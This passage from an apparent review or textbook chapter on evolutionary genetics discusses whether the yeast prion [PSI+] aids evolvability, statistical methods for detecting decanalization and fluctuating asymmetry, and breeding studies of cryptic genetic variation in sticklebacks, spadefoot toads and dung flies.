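| Offspring produced sexually | 1 in 1,000 |
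| Sexual offspring produced by random mating in the population | 1 in 100 |
| Effective population size | 5 million |

In a *prf⁺* population of this size, about 50 cells become [PSI+] each generation, whereas a mutation destroys any particular stop codon only about once in 80 generations.

If adapting to a new environment requires just one longer protein, [PSI+] is of little use. Mutants that have lost the stop codon are already present or soon appear. They make the longer protein every time they translate the gene, while [PSI+] cells make it about 1 percent of the time, so the mutants outcompete them and *prf⁺* gains no advantage.

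The outcome can change if adaptation requires two longer proteins that work only together. A cell with mutations that destroy both stop codons is extremely unlikely to exist at the start, but a [PSI+] cell makes a little of both proteins immediately. Its descendants spread, and *prf⁺* spreads with them. Later, mutations destroy one stop codon in some of these cells and the second in others. Once recombination combines the two mutations, the cells no longer need the prion. Those that lose it take over, because they make both proteins in full without misreading thousands of other genes. By then *prf⁺* may have replaced *prf⁰* completely.

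In Griswold and Masel's simulations, selection favoured *prf⁺* when adaptation required two changes, but not when it required one. The result was the same when yeast reproduced sexually ten times as often as the table assumes. When one offspring in ten was produced sexually, *prf⁺* survived only if the adaptation gave a large advantage.

The useful environment can be very rare because *prf⁺* reduces fitness so little. It turns one cell in 100,000 into [PSI+] each generation, so even if every converted cell dies, average fitness falls by no more than that fraction. In the simulations, *prf⁺* increased as long as a useful environment arrived more than about once in 500,000 generations.

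That environment also has to last long enough for [PSI+] cells to take over. Their rise from 1 to 99 percent of the population takes about 9,000 generations if the prion raises fitness by 0.1 percent, and about 90 if it raises fitness by 10 percent. True and Lindquist had suggested that [PSI+] might help yeast alternate between warm, well-fed summers and cold, hungry winters. Unless the advantage is large, a season is too short for the process that Griswold and Masel describe.

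The model shows that selection could have favoured the switch under plausible conditions, but not that it did. Its conclusion also depends on yeast sometimes needing two changes that are each useless or slightly harmful alone. Partridge and Barton (2000) had already questioned this assumption in *Natural Selection*. They saw no evidence that the steps towards a complex adaptation are harmful, and thought that several random changes at once would rarely help. Masel answers that the variants [PSI+] reveals are not entirely random, because weak selection has already removed many of the worst ones.

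### A side effect or a disease

Partridge and Barton thought it simpler to treat the extra variation as a side effect of disrupted gene expression. Breaking many other parts of a cell also exposes hidden variation, and biologists don't think those parts evolved to break. On this view, the N and M regions of Sup35 persist because they have another function, and their tendency to form a prion is an accident.

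When True and Lindquist deleted N and M in two strains, growth changed in several conditions, usually in ways that matched neither [PSI+] nor [psi−] cells. With the drug benomyl, the strains grew better without these regions. These results suggest that N and M affect something besides the prion, but they do not explain why selection would keep them.

Supporters of the evolvability hypothesis point to the age of the prion-forming region. According to Tyedmers and colleagues, its sequence has changed greatly over more than 800 million years of fungal evolution, but the region has kept its unusual mix of amino acids and its ability to form prions. Fitzpatrick and colleagues consider it unresolved whether selection preserved the prion itself or some other function of the region. If the other function needs the same mix of amino acids, the ability to form prions could have persisted as a by-product.

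Reed Wickner and colleagues go further and describe [PSI+] as a disease of yeast. The Sup35 protein can fold into many prion variants, and Wickner's group argues that laboratory strains make [PSI+] look milder than it is because researchers keep the variants that let cells grow well. In 2011 the group reported that more than half of the [PSI+] variants they examined made cells sick or killed them. They kept the cells alive by also giving them a shortened Sup35 that cannot join the prion clumps.

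Even [PSI+] variants that cells normally tolerate can become toxic when the cells make more Sup35. *Yeast Sup35 Prion Structure* tested 15 such variants, which fell into "strong" and "weak" types. Extra copies of the *SUP35* gene were highly toxic or lethal to cells with strong variants but had little effect on cells with weak ones. A strong prion can pull so much of the Sup35 into clumps that too little remains to end translation.

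Different variants also affect different stop codons. *Detection system− and strain−dependent diversity of de novo [PSI+] prion generation* used cells with stop codons in genes for making adenine or uracil. The cells had to read through these codons to grow without those substances. In one strain, none of the [PSI+] clones selected for growth without uracil could grow without adenine. Among 18 clones selected for growth without adenine, six could also grow without uracil, six could not and six gave mixed results. A test based on one stop codon can therefore miss some [PSI+] cells. This makes it harder to measure how often the prion appears, which is one of the main numbers in Griswold and Masel's model.

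Lethal variants do not rule out an evolutionary advantage. Even if half of all switches killed the cell, the reduction in a *prf⁺* lineage's fitness could not exceed the switching rate. A large population would still produce many surviving [PSI+] cells, although useful ones would arise half as often. But an experimenter who studies only the survivors will overestimate how often a switch is beneficial.

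### Rare in wild yeast

If [PSI+] were useful, one might expect to find it in nature. In 2005 Wickner's group looked for it in 70 wild strains and found none. When a [PSI+] cell mates with a [psi−] cell, the offspring normally inherit the prion, so the group argued that even a slightly harmful prion should be common. By this argument, [PSI+] must do real harm to be so rare.

Randal Halfmann, Susan Lindquist and colleagues then tested about 700 wild strains and reported in 2012 that around ten carried [PSI+]. The review *Pernicious Pathogens or Expedient Elements of Inheritance* describes a wine strain that resisted acid and the antifungal drug fluconazole, and a strain from grapes that resisted chemicals that damage DNA. These traits disappeared when the researchers temporarily blocked Hsp104, a protein that yeast prions need to multiply. About half of the traits caused by [PSI+] and another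 prion, [MOT3+], were beneficial, compared with the quarter reported for [PSI+] in laboratory strains.

The survey refutes the claim that [PSI+] exists only in laboratories, but the higher share of beneficial traits may partly reflect which strains still carry the prion. If it arises equally often in all strains but selection quickly removes it wherever it does serious harm, a survey will find it mostly in strains that tolerate it or benefit from it, even if most switches are harmful. Blocking Hsp104 also removes other prions, so the loss of a trait does not by itself prove that Sup35 caused it. Resistance to a drug in the laboratory may not help a strain where it normally lives, though resistance to acid could well be useful in wine.

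A frequency of about 1 percent would also be expected if the prion were slightly harmful but kept reappearing. If mating has little effect on the prion's frequency, that frequency should settle near the prion's rate of appearance divided by the reduction in fitness it causes, as it would for a harmful allele. With a rate of one in 100,000, a frequency of 1 percent implies that [PSI+] reduces fitness by about 0.1 percent.

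If yeast often mate with unrelated cells, the same prion frequency implies that [PSI+] reduces fitness much more, because selection must also offset the prion's spread by mating. Griswold and Masel's figures imply that only one offspring in 100,000 comes from random mating. A reduction in fitness just above one in 100,000 would then stop a rare prion from spreading this way. In 2012 Wickner's group estimated that yeast mate with unrelated cells about once in every 100 cell divisions, roughly a thousand times as often, and concluded that even the mildest forms of [PSI+] reduce fitness by more than 1 percent.

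The evolution of the switch also depends on how often unrelated cells mate. Griswold and Masel simulated rates up to about one offspring in 1,000, and at that rate *prf⁺* already needed strong selection to survive. Wickner's estimate is ten times higher. If it is correct, the simulations do not show that selection could favour *prf⁺* in real yeast.

Yeast in the wild also spend much of their time starved and not dividing, and growth experiments miss any effects the prion has in this state. Wang, Melki and Kabani (2017), in *A prolonged chronological lifespan is an unexpected benefit of the [PSI+] prion*, put cells in fresh medium and followed the cultures for 30 days. In one strain, the number of cells able to form colonies peaked after about a week. By day 30 it had fallen to about 15 percent of the peak in cultures with a strong [PSI+] variant, 5 percent in those with a weak one and 1 percent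 in [psi−] cultures. The prion did not change how fast this strain grew in rich medium.

Longer survival could be a large advantage, but it is poor evidence that [PSI+] works by revealing hidden variation. The increase appeared in all three genetic backgrounds that Wang and colleagues tested, whereas the effects of revealed variation should differ between strains. It also persisted after they removed the prion, even though the cells had not reproduced sexually. They suggest that [PSI+] may cause another heritable change, perhaps a second prion. Another group also found that [PSI+] cells lived longer, but removing the prion shortened those cells' lives.

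### Which claims the evidence supports

The evidence that [PSI+] reveals hidden variation is strong, because its effects differ between strains and researchers have traced many of them to readthrough. These effects sometimes help in the laboratory, though they do harm more often. It is less certain that they help in nature, because some wild strains have potentially useful traits that depend on a prion, but nobody has shown that those traits helped the strains survive where they lived.

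There is much less evidence that the switch evolved because it helps. Stress-induced switching and the long history of the prion-forming region are consistent with that explanation, but also with the switch being a side effect. A 2007 study by Michael Giacomelli, Adam Hancock and Masel provides more specific evidence. A gene can lose its stop codon when a mutation changes the codon itself, or when an insertion or deletion shifts the three-letter reading frame. Only the first kind of change adds the same tail to the protein as [PSI+] does. In yeast, such changes were more common than expected from mutation alone, and more common than in species that do not form the prion.

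We would expect this pattern if [PSI+] had often exposed a longer protein to selection before a mutation made it permanent. But [psi−] cells also read through stop codons occasionally, so selection could have acted on some of these tails without the prion. The pattern also concerns what happened to the genes that [PSI+] exposed, and the prion could have had this effect whether it was a switch that selection favoured or only a side effect.

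Partridge and Barton proposed a more direct test, in which yeast with and without the N and M regions would compete in constant and changing environments. If selection maintains these regions because they make yeast more evolvable, they should provide a greater advantage when conditions change. But deleting N and M also affects growth in other ways. It would be better to compare yeast with normal Sup35 to yeast with a version that keeps the regions' other functions but cannot form a prion.

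## Measuring lost canalization: trait variance and left-right asymmetry under stress

Most claims that an animal or plant has lost canalization rest on the observation that individuals vary more after a mutation or stressful treatment than before it. Hermisson and Wagner consider it one of the most solid generalizations in genetics that populations with a major mutation vary more, but they claim only that part of this added variation is genetic. The rest could come from differences in environment or chance events in development, neither of which requires hidden alleles.

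### The parts of a variance

The variance of a trait, V_P, has four parts:

V_P = V_G + V_E + V_GE + V_N

V_G comes from differences between the average values of genotypes, and it includes V_A. V_E comes from differences in surroundings, such as the amount of food in a vial. V_GE arises because some genotypes respond to those differences more than others do. V_N is developmental noise, the variation that remains among individuals with the same genes and the same surroundings. (The V_E in earlier formulas included noise.) In this invented example, heat can raise the total from 10 to 15 in three ways:

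| Part | Usual temperature | Heat exposes hidden alleles | Heat makes surroundings matter more | Heat makes development noisier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V_G | 2 | 7 | 2 | 2 |
| V_E | 3 | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| V_GE | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| V_N | 4 | 4 | 4 | 9 |
| V_P | 10 | 15 | 15 | 15 |

The heated populations all have the same total variance, but heat released genetic variation only in the one where V_G is 7. In the other two, the genetic share of the variance falls from 20 to 13 percent, so selection would be less effective than before. The V_GE in the table covers only small differences within one temperature. Gene-by-environment interaction between the usual temperature and the heat appears as the rise in V_G from 2 to 7.

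Researchers can separate some of these parts with genetically uniform lines. Differences between the means of lines reared together estimate V_G, and differences within a line estimate the other three parts combined. Pedigrees allow a similar separation in populations without such lines. Dworkin warns that a change in variance in a mixed population may have little to do with canalization, because genotypes can differ in how well they survive the treatment.

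For variation within a line j, Dworkin suggests the measure

V_j = |CV_j,E1 − CV_j,E2|

where CV is the *coefficient of variation*, the standard deviation divided by the mean. The formula drops the sign of the difference, so a line that becomes more uniform under stress can get the same score as one that becomes more variable. Anyone using it to look for decanalization has to report the direction as well.

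### Effects of scale

Larger traits tend to vary more in absolute terms. If heat made every wing a fifth shorter, the standard deviation of wing length would also fall by a fifth and the variance by 36 percent, even though development would be no more precise.

Suppose flies' wings average 2.0 mm at the usual temperature, with a standard deviation of 0.040 mm, and 1.6 mm in the heat, with a standard deviation of 0.036 mm. The variance falls by 19 percent in the heat, but the coefficient of variation, which measures spread relative to the mean, rises from 2 to 2.25 percent.

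Taking logarithms before calculating the variance has much the same effect as using the coefficient of variation. Both corrections assume that the standard deviation grows in proportion to the mean, which is not true of every trait. In a Poisson distribution the variance equals the mean, so the coefficient of variation falls from 50 percent at a mean of 4 to 25 percent at a mean of 16, even if the same random process produces both counts. Neither correction accounts for fixed limits, such as the 100 percent maximum that leaves a survival rate of 99 percent little room to vary upwards.

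### How large a rise has to be

Variances are hard to estimate precisely. For a normally distributed trait, the natural logarithm of a variance measured in n individuals has a standard error of about √(2/(n − 1)). With 100 animals that is 0.14, and the difference between two such groups has a standard error of √(4/99), or about 0.20. The difference in log variance is significant at the 5 percent level only if it exceeds 1.96 × 0.20, or 0.39, which means that one estimated variance must be at least about 1.5 times the other. Even if the true ratio is 1.5, the experiment will give a significant result only about half the time. With the same 200 animals, a difference in means would be significant if it exceeded just 0.28 standard deviations.

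Released genetic variation may be too small to detect in this way. In the table above, doubling V_G from 2 to 4 would raise the total only from 10 to 12. An 80 percent chance of detecting that 20 percent rise would require about 950 animals in each group.

These figures assume a normal distribution. If a trait's distribution has long tails, a few extreme individuals strongly influence the variance. For the double exponential, a standard long-tailed distribution, the standard error with 100 animals per group is 0.32 instead of 0.20. When no real difference exists, a researcher who still used 1.5 as the threshold would find one about one time in five instead of one in twenty.

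*Levene-type tests* are less sensitive to this problem. The researcher replaces each measurement with its absolute distance from its group's mean, then compares the groups' average distances as if they were ordinary measurements. Distances from the median work better for skewed traits. These tests do not remove effects of scale, so any log transformation has to come first.

Measuring more animals does not help if they represent too few genotypes. Dworkin points out that measuring more individuals from one line only improves the estimate for that line, so a comparison of two lines has a sample size of two. Even if an experimenter measured 20 different lines in each environment and knew their means exactly, the variance between lines would have to rise about 2.5-fold for the increase to be significant. If the lines are closely related, the effective sample size is even smaller.

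### Whisker number in Tabby mice

In *Selection for an Invariant Character, Vibrissa Number, in the House Mouse*, Dun and Fraser (1959) used selective breeding to test whether the extra variation in *Tabby* mice is genetic. They counted the secondary vibrissae, whiskers that grow in five groups outside the main rows on the snout. A mouse normally has 19, and the *Tabby* mutation roughly halves that number. When they selected for more or fewer whiskers, the number changed in both directions, so some of the variation was genetic.

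Two lines of mice, one selected for more whiskers and the other for fewer, carried both the Tabby and the normal allele, but only Tabby mice were selected. Whisker number still rose in the normal mice of the upward line and fell in those of the downward line. Some of the alleles favoured in Tabby mice could therefore affect normal mice too, although whisker number had hardly varied in normal mice before.

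Rendel's model, in which a curve converts a single hidden quantity into the trait, can explain this result. Suppose that the hidden quantity averages 8 in normal mice, with a standard deviation of 1, and that any value from 5 to 11 gives exactly 19 whiskers. Only about one normal mouse in 370 then has a different number. Below 5, each unit lost removes three whiskers. If *Tabby* lowers the average to 2, mutants have 10 whiskers on average, with a standard deviation of 3. If selection then raises the hidden quantity by 2 in every mouse, Tabby mice gain almost six whiskers on average, and the 16 percent of normal mice whose hidden quantity now exceeds 11 grow more than 19.

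Fraser and Kindred (1960), in *Selection for an Invariant Character, Vibrissa Number, in the House Mouse II*, extended the selection to 13 generations and examined what limited the variation. Two years later, in *Selection for an invariant Character, Vibrissa Number, in the House Mouse III*, they reported that the five groups of whiskers responded differently from one another. The groups also responded differently when the researchers bred from the rare mice that had abnormal whisker numbers without the *Tabby* mutation. A single hidden quantity could produce this pattern only if it followed a different curve in each group, so whisker number probably depends on more than one.

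Selection can also favour constancy. Lyne, Henrikson and Hollis (1970), in *Selection for Constancy of Expression of the Tabby Gene in the Mouse*, selected mice with one Tabby and one normal allele for exactly 15 whiskers. The variance in whisker number fell, and the *probit width* of the 15-whisker class rose slightly. Probit width is the range of the hidden quantity that gives a particular number, measured in standard deviations. In the example above, the class of 19 has a probit width of 6.

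A wider class could mean that selection had canalized the new number, as Waddington's theory predicts, or that it had removed genetic variation, since a smaller standard deviation makes the same range count as wider. But siblings with other combinations of the two alleles became more variable, which is hard to explain by a general loss of genetic variation. Lyne and colleagues found much the same pattern when they selected for exactly 7 whiskers in mice without a normal allele.

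### Comparing left and right

The left and right sides of an animal have the same genes and almost the same surroundings, so small random differences between them can be used to measure noise in development. These differences are called fluctuating asymmetry. Van Dongen describes it as an estimate of developmental instability, an individual's inability to buffer its development against random disturbances. *Fluctuating asymmetry* (2010) reviews similar methods for forms with other kinds of symmetry, including radial and helical.

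The usual indices are the average of |R − L| and the variance of R − L, where R and L are the measurements of the right and left sides. For a normal distribution centred on zero, the average of |R − L| is about 0.8 times the standard deviation of R − L, so the indices carry the same information. Two other kinds of asymmetry can distort them. In *directional asymmetry*, the same side is larger in most individuals, as the right lung is in humans. In *antisymmetry*, nearly every individual has one larger side, but that side differs between individuals, as with the claws of male fiddler crabs.

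| Pattern | R − L in six animals | Mean of R − L | Mean of \|R − L\| | Variance of R − L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluctuating asymmetry | −2, −1, 0, 0, 1, 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Directional plus fluctuating asymmetry | 3, 4, 5, 5, 6, 7 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Antisymmetry | −6, −5, −4, 4, 5, 6 | 0 | 5 | 30.8 |

Directional asymmetry raises the mean absolute difference fivefold here without changing the variance. Antisymmetry raises both, and the mean signed difference does not reveal it, so researchers need to plot the individual differences and look for two peaks.

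Measurement error can also look like asymmetry. If each measurement has an error variance of 1, measuring each side once adds 2 to the variance of R − L. The animals with fluctuating asymmetry in the table would then appear to have a variance of 4, half of it due to error.

Repeated measurements let researchers remove this error with a *side-by-individual analysis of variance*. For *A Single Basis for Developmental Buffering of Drosophila Wing Shape*, Breuker, Patterson and Klingenberg (2006) photographed both wings of 72 fruit flies twice and marked 15 points on each photograph twice. The analysis separates the variation in wing shape by source and calculates a *mean square* for each, which is that source's share of the variation divided by its number of independent comparisons.

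| Source | What it mainly measures | Mean square (millionths) |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals | Differences between flies | 74.0 |
| Sides | Directional asymmetry | 57.0 |
| Individuals × sides | Fluctuating asymmetry, plus error | 16.7 |
| Photographs of the same wing | Error | 0.403 |
| Markings of the same photograph | Error | 0.378 |

The interaction between individuals and sides measures how far each fly's left-right difference departs from the average difference. Subtracting the error (0.403) from the interaction (16.7) and dividing by the four measurements per wing gives an estimate of fluctuating asymmetry of about 4.1. Error was negligible in this experiment because the interaction was 41 times as large. With only one measurement of each wing, error would have made up about 9 percent of the apparent asymmetry.

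### Why asymmetry cannot reveal hidden alleles

In the one-locus example, bb and BB both score 10 in the usual environment, but in the new one bb scores 10 and BB scores 12. If the score were the length of a fly's wings, each fly's left and right wings would still match, so R − L would be zero in both environments. Dworkin notes that variation within an individual has no genetic component unless mutations are common among its own cells.

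Asymmetry can still help to interpret a change in variance. If variance among individuals increases but asymmetry does not, developmental noise is an unlikely cause. An accident very early in development is an exception, because it may affect both sides equally.

Asymmetry would be even more useful if the mechanisms that limit noise also limited the effects of genes and surroundings. Poorly buffered genotypes should then be both more asymmetric and more variable. Breuker and colleagues tested this with 115 strains of fruit fly, each missing a different stretch of DNA but otherwise genetically uniform. The strains differed in both asymmetry and variation between individuals by more than differences between their rearing vials could explain.

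For wing shape, the more asymmetric strains also varied more between individuals. The correlation was 0.49 when Breuker and colleagues treated all aspects of shape equally, and 0.67 when they gave more weight to aspects that usually vary little. The points on the wing that varied most between flies also tended to vary most between sides. For wing size, the correlation was 0.07, which is not significant. Breuker and colleagues suggest that size depends more on how much food each larva gets, which affects both wings equally.

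The correlation for shape is weaker evidence of shared buffering than it seems, because noise contributes to both variation between individuals and left-right asymmetry. If noise were the only source of differences, the variance among flies in the average of their two wings would be a quarter of the variance of R − L. Variation between individuals was only slightly above this minimum for shape, but far above it for size. The correlation for shape may therefore show mainly that the missing DNA changed the amount of noise. It does not show how well the strains resist the effects of genetic differences, because flies of the same strain were genetically identical.

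A more variable strain does not necessarily have weaker buffering. Breuker and colleagues point out that variation depends on both how much disturbance enters development and how much of it the organism suppresses. Their measurements could not separate the two.

A single gene can have a large effect on asymmetry. Debat, Bloyer and colleagues (2011), in *Developmental Stability*, traced wing asymmetry in fruit flies to overactivity of the gene *Cyclin G*. *Genome-wide screen for deficiencies modifying Cyclin G-induced developmental instability in Drosophila melanogaster* later identified 16 missing stretches of DNA that reduce this asymmetry, two of them to about a quarter, and 13 that increase it. Across these strains, asymmetry correlated with variation between individuals at 0.67. Choosing strains for unusually high or low asymmetry tends to strengthen such a correlation, so the link is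 probably weaker among flies in general. The more asymmetric strains had smaller wings, so a simple effect of scale cannot explain their asymmetry.

Results from other organisms are mixed. *Associations Between Developmental Stability, Canalization, and Phenotypic Plasticity* reports only a few positive correlations between asymmetry and variation between individuals, in species that had experienced varied conditions early or drought late. Stress appeared to reduce both measures. But the same work cites a study in which a non-lethal dose of insecticide made the wings of the bug *Triatoma infestans* less symmetrical and more variable.

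### Asymmetry as a sign of stress or poor fitness

Early reports that various disturbances increase asymmetry led many biologists to recommend it as a convenient measure of stress. Some controlled experiments support this. In *Genetics and geometry of canalization and developmental stability in Drosophila subobscura*, Santos, Fernández Iriarte and Céspedes (2005) used fruit fly lines with known chromosomes and found that wing size developed more stably at the optimal temperature and in flies whose two copies of the chromosomes differed more.

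In other experiments, stress does obvious harm without changing asymmetry. For *Does fluctuating asymmetry of wing traits capture relative environmental stress* (2021), Symanski and Redak reared painted lady butterflies at 25 or 32 °C on diets with different proportions of protein and carbohydrate. The treatments affected how many pupae died or produced badly malformed wings, but the asymmetry of three measures of wing size did not change.

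Deaths can hide an increase in asymmetry, because experimenters measure only the survivors. In the extreme case where stress kills the most asymmetric fifth of a population, the variance of R − L among the survivors falls by more than half, so an experimenter could miss even a doubling of developmental noise. Symanski and Redak found that asymmetry was a poor indicator of stress in the surviving butterflies, but noise could still have increased in the animals that died.

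*How reproducible are the measurements of leaf fluctuating asymmetry?* reports that more than half of the 28 studies that one review used as examples did not detect the expected increase in asymmetry under natural stress. In an earlier study, the same researchers examined 18 species of woody plants growing near 18 sources of industrial pollution. Their assistants measured the leaves without knowing their origin or the hypothesis, and pollution had no overall effect on asymmetry. This blinded result is stronger evidence than the count of failed studies, because differences between sides are small enough for an observer's expectations to influence the measurements.

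Small samples can make a weak effect look both unreliable and large. Suppose stress raises the variance of R − L by 20 percent, and many teams each compare two groups of 30 animals. At that sample size, the variance ratio must be about 2.1 or more to be significant. About 7 percent of the teams would find a significant increase, and each of them would report that the variance had at least doubled. If journals published only those results, the literature would exaggerate the effect several times over.

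A *meta-analysis* pools effect sizes from many studies, but it has the same bias if weak results remain unpublished. Beasley, Bonisoli-Alquati and Mousseau (2013), in *The use of fluctuating asymmetry as a measure*, carried out a meta-analysis on insects because inconsistent results had made biologists doubt that asymmetry was a reliable sign of environmental stress. A *funnel graph*, which plots each study's effect against its sample size, is one way to look for missing studies. Small studies should scatter widely on both sides of the large ones. If most of the small studies with weak or negative effects are absent, selective publication is a likely reason. Palmer (1999), in *Detecting Publication Bias in Meta-analyses*, used research on asymmetry and sexual selection as a case study of this problem.

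By 2002, some researchers no longer accepted asymmetry as a universal measure of developmental stability. A *Biological Reviews* article from that year, quoted in the University of Alberta's *Contributions to the scientific literature on subtle asymmetries*, described this belief as widely held but poorly substantiated. It concluded from experiments and field studies that asymmetry "does not consistently index stress or fitness".

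Asymmetry can be a poor guide to an individual's fitness even if developmental noise is harmful. If R − L has a standard deviation of 1.5 in poorly buffered animals and 1 in well-buffered ones, a random animal from the first group will be more asymmetric than a random animal from the second only 63 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if the groups did not differ. Measuring several independent traits gives a better estimate of one animal's developmental noise, and measuring many animals gives a better estimate for a genotype. Breuker and colleagues had at least 50 flies for 95 of their strains, so their evidence for genetic differences in noise is much stronger than any correlation between an individual animal's asymmetry and its mating success.

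## Breeding studies of genetic variance in novel environments

A trait's total variance can fall while the part that selection can act on rises. *Feed competition reduces heritable variation for body weight in Litopenaeus vannamei* compared farmed shrimp that could eat as much as they liked with others on restricted feed. The total variance in body weight was slightly lower on restricted feed, about 9 square grams rather than 10. But the variance due to the animals' own genes was roughly three times as high, and its share of the total rose from about a tenth to between a quarter and a third. Biologists need to know which animals are related to detect a change like this.

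### Estimating V_A from half-siblings

The usual method is to mate each of many males, called sires, with several females. Offspring with the same father and different mothers are half-siblings. Each inherits a random half of the sire's alleles, so if the summed average effects of his alleles put him A units above the population mean, his offspring will average A/2 units above it. The variance of A/2 across sires is a quarter of the variance of A, which gives

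V_A = 4 × (variance among sires).

Fathers are useful in these breeding studies because in many species they contribute only sperm. Full siblings also share a mother, whose health or egg size can make them alike. Dominance can add to this resemblance because full siblings can inherit the same pair of alleles at a locus.

Additive genetic variance (V_A) is estimated here as four times the variance among sires, so the standard error is also multiplied by four. Suppose V_A is 4, the total variance is 20, and a researcher measures 19 offspring from each of 36 sires, with each offspring having a different mother. The true variance among sires is 1, but chance differences between offspring raise the variance of the family averages to 2. Subtracting the part expected from chance leaves an estimate of 1 with a standard error of about 0.48. The 95 percent interval for V_A then runs from about 0.3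 to 7.7, even with 684 animals measured.

To compare environments, researchers split each family and raise some of its members in familiar conditions and some in novel ones. A difference in V_A then cannot come from having sampled different genotypes in the two places. Splitting families also shows whether the same genotypes do best in both environments, which researchers express as the *cross-environment genetic correlation*. In this invented example, three genotypes respond to a new environment in four ways:

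| Pattern | Usual environment | New environment | Genetic variance | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Differences grow | 9, 10, 11 | 8, 10, 12 | 0.67 to 2.67 | +1 |
| Ranks reverse | 9, 10, 11 | 11, 10, 9 | 0.67 in both | −1 |
| Both | 9, 10, 11 | 12, 10, 8 | 0.67 to 2.67 | −1 |
| Hidden differences appear | 10, 10, 10 | 8, 10, 12 | 0 to 2.67 | undefined |

If σ₁ and σ₂ are the genetic standard deviations in the two environments and r is the correlation, the variance of the genotypes' responses is

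(σ₁ − σ₂)² + 2σ₁σ₂(1 − r).

The first term measures the change in spread and the second measures the change in ranking. Both are gene-by-environment interaction, but they imply different histories. When ranks reverse, selection in the home environment may have been acting against the alleles that are useful in the new one. Those alleles were exposed to selection all along, so it should have kept them rare.

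### Sticklebacks, spadefoots and dung flies

Oceanic threespine sticklebacks (*Gasterosteus aculeatus*) vary little in size in the sea, but they have repeatedly colonised fresh water and quickly evolved smaller bodies there. Katrina McGuigan and colleagues reared oceanic fish at low salinity and at the high salinity of the sea for *Cryptic Genetic Variation and Body Size Evolution in Threespine Stickleback* (2010). Genetic variance in body size was low at high salinity and significantly higher at low salinity. The shrimp study quotes their estimates of V_A as 0.085 and 3.289, respectively. McGuigan, Nishimura and colleagues describe a half-sibling design for the same comparison in body shape in *Environment, Additive Genetic Variance and Evolvability of Body Shape in Threespine Stickleback*.

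V_A for size rises about 39-fold at low salinity. That ratio is imprecise because the lower estimate is close to zero, but a simple scale effect cannot explain it. If the standard deviation grew in proportion to the mean, a 39-fold rise in variance would require the fish to be about six times as large.

Genetic variation in size was less hidden in the marine stickleback population studied in *The mean and variance of climate change in the oceans*. Size was heritable at several temperatures, and the genetic correlations between temperatures were positive, but the genetic variance still changed with conditions. It was highest at 21 °C in young fish, while among older fish it was highest in those exposed to randomly varying temperatures.

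Spadefoot toads are the best-known case involving food. Most tadpoles eat detritus, but those of the genus *Spea* can also develop into carnivores, with large jaw muscles and short guts, when they eat shrimp. Ledón-Rettig, Pfennig and Crespi (2010), in *Diet and hormonal manipulation reveal cryptic genetic variation*, used a related species that lacks the carnivorous form, Couch's spadefoot (*Scaphiopus couchii*), as a stand-in for the ancestor of *Spea*. They split nine families of full siblings between ground fish food, which resembles detritus, and brine shrimp. Each family had nine boxes of five tadpoles on each diet. These were the estimated heritabilities:

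| Trait | Detritus | Shrimp |
|---|---|---|
| Body length | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Developmental stage | 0 | 0.33 |
| Gut length, adjusted for size | 0.12 | 0.28 |
| Jaw muscle width, adjusted for size | 0.19 | 0.19 |

The variance among families in body length was about ten times as high on shrimp, while the total variance was slightly lower. The result for gut length is weaker because the 95 percent intervals overlap (−0.04 to 0.25 and 0.13 to 0.40), and Ledón-Rettig and colleagues counted a difference as significant if they did not. That rule is stricter than an ordinary test, so the difference could still be real. Jaw muscles, one of the most distinctive features of the *Spea* carnivore, showed no release of variation.

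Eating shrimp also raised the tadpoles' levels of the stress hormone corticosterone. When Ledón-Rettig and colleagues gave the hormone to tadpoles fed detritus, heritability rose for gut length and developmental stage, hardly changed for body length, and fell from 0.22 to 0.02 for jaw muscle width. The hormone may help to reveal family differences, but it does not reproduce the whole effect of the diet, because it lengthened guts on average and shrimp shortened them.

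Because each family consisted of full siblings, the resemblance within families could include dominance and maternal effects. The mothers had lived in similar laboratory conditions for two or three years, and their condition did not predict their offspring's traits, which makes some maternal effects unlikely. Ledón-Rettig and colleagues call a selection experiment the next critical step, though they considered a multigenerational one infeasible with these toads.

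Female yellow dung flies (*Scathophaga stercoraria*) usually have three compartments for storing sperm, but a few have four. David Berger and colleagues reared flies from 12 populations at three temperatures and reported in 2011 that warmth made the fourth compartment more common and exposed hidden genetic differences. *A cost of cryptic female choice in the yellow dung fly* (Ward, Wilson and Reim, 2008) reports that artificial selection changed the number of compartments, which shows that the trait can evolve.

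The visible genetic variance of a trait with only two forms depends on how common each form is. Suppose, as in the crossvein model, that a fly grows a fourth compartment when some hidden quantity exceeds a threshold. Suppose also that warmth raises the average of this quantity, so that 30 percent of females have four compartments instead of 1 percent. The visible V_A is the V_A of the hidden quantity multiplied by the square of the height of the bell curve at the threshold, so it would rise about 170-fold even if no allele changed its effect on the hidden quantity. Selection can act on this added variance, but the rise does not show that warmth disrupted any buffering.

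It is also unclear whether the fourth compartment is useful. Biologists have suggested that it helps females sort sperm from different males. But *Growth rate mediates hidden developmental plasticity of female yellow dung fly reproductive morphology* found that having a fourth compartment was closely tied to growth rate and more common in flies with slightly asymmetric wings and legs, so it could be a side effect of disturbed development. In a closely related species, the same kinds of stress had the opposite effect on the number of compartments.

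### No general rise across studies

These cases are well known partly because their results were striking. To look for a general pattern, Riley, Oostra and Plaistow (2023), in *Does the definition of a novel environment affect the ability to detect cryptic genetic variation?*, combined 37 comparisons from 21 studies of 20 species. All the studies measured several traits in a familiar and a novel environment within one generation, before selection could change the population. Riley and colleagues added up the genetic variance across each study's traits and calculated the standardised difference between environments, with a positive value meaning more genetic variance in the novel one.

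The average was 0.02, with a 95 percent interval from −0.32 to 0.36. But sampling error could not explain about 96 percent of the variation among the results, and most of that variation lay between studies. The average was therefore near zero because the results included both rises and falls. Combining traits can also hide changes when a rise in one trait offsets a fall in another.

Riley and colleagues suspected that earlier meta-analyses had disagreed because "novel" covered different kinds of conditions. They classed an environment as *absolute* if it contained something the population had never met, such as a new predator, pollutant or type of food, and as *extreme* if it changed the amount or frequency of something familiar, such as heat. They expected absolute novelty to reveal more genetic variance, since selection could not have shaped a response to it. The 20 absolute and 17 extreme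 comparisons did not differ significantly. But the classification relied on what the original researchers knew about each population's past, which is often very little. Most of the novel environments were also stressful, so the data could not separate the effects of novelty from those of stress.

The breeding design mattered more:

| Type of estimate | Comparisons | Average difference | 95 percent interval |
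|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow-sense (V_A only) | 16 | −0.45 | −0.86 to −0.04 |
| Broad-sense (all genetic effects, often with maternal ones) | 21 | 0.40 | −0.18 to 0.98 |

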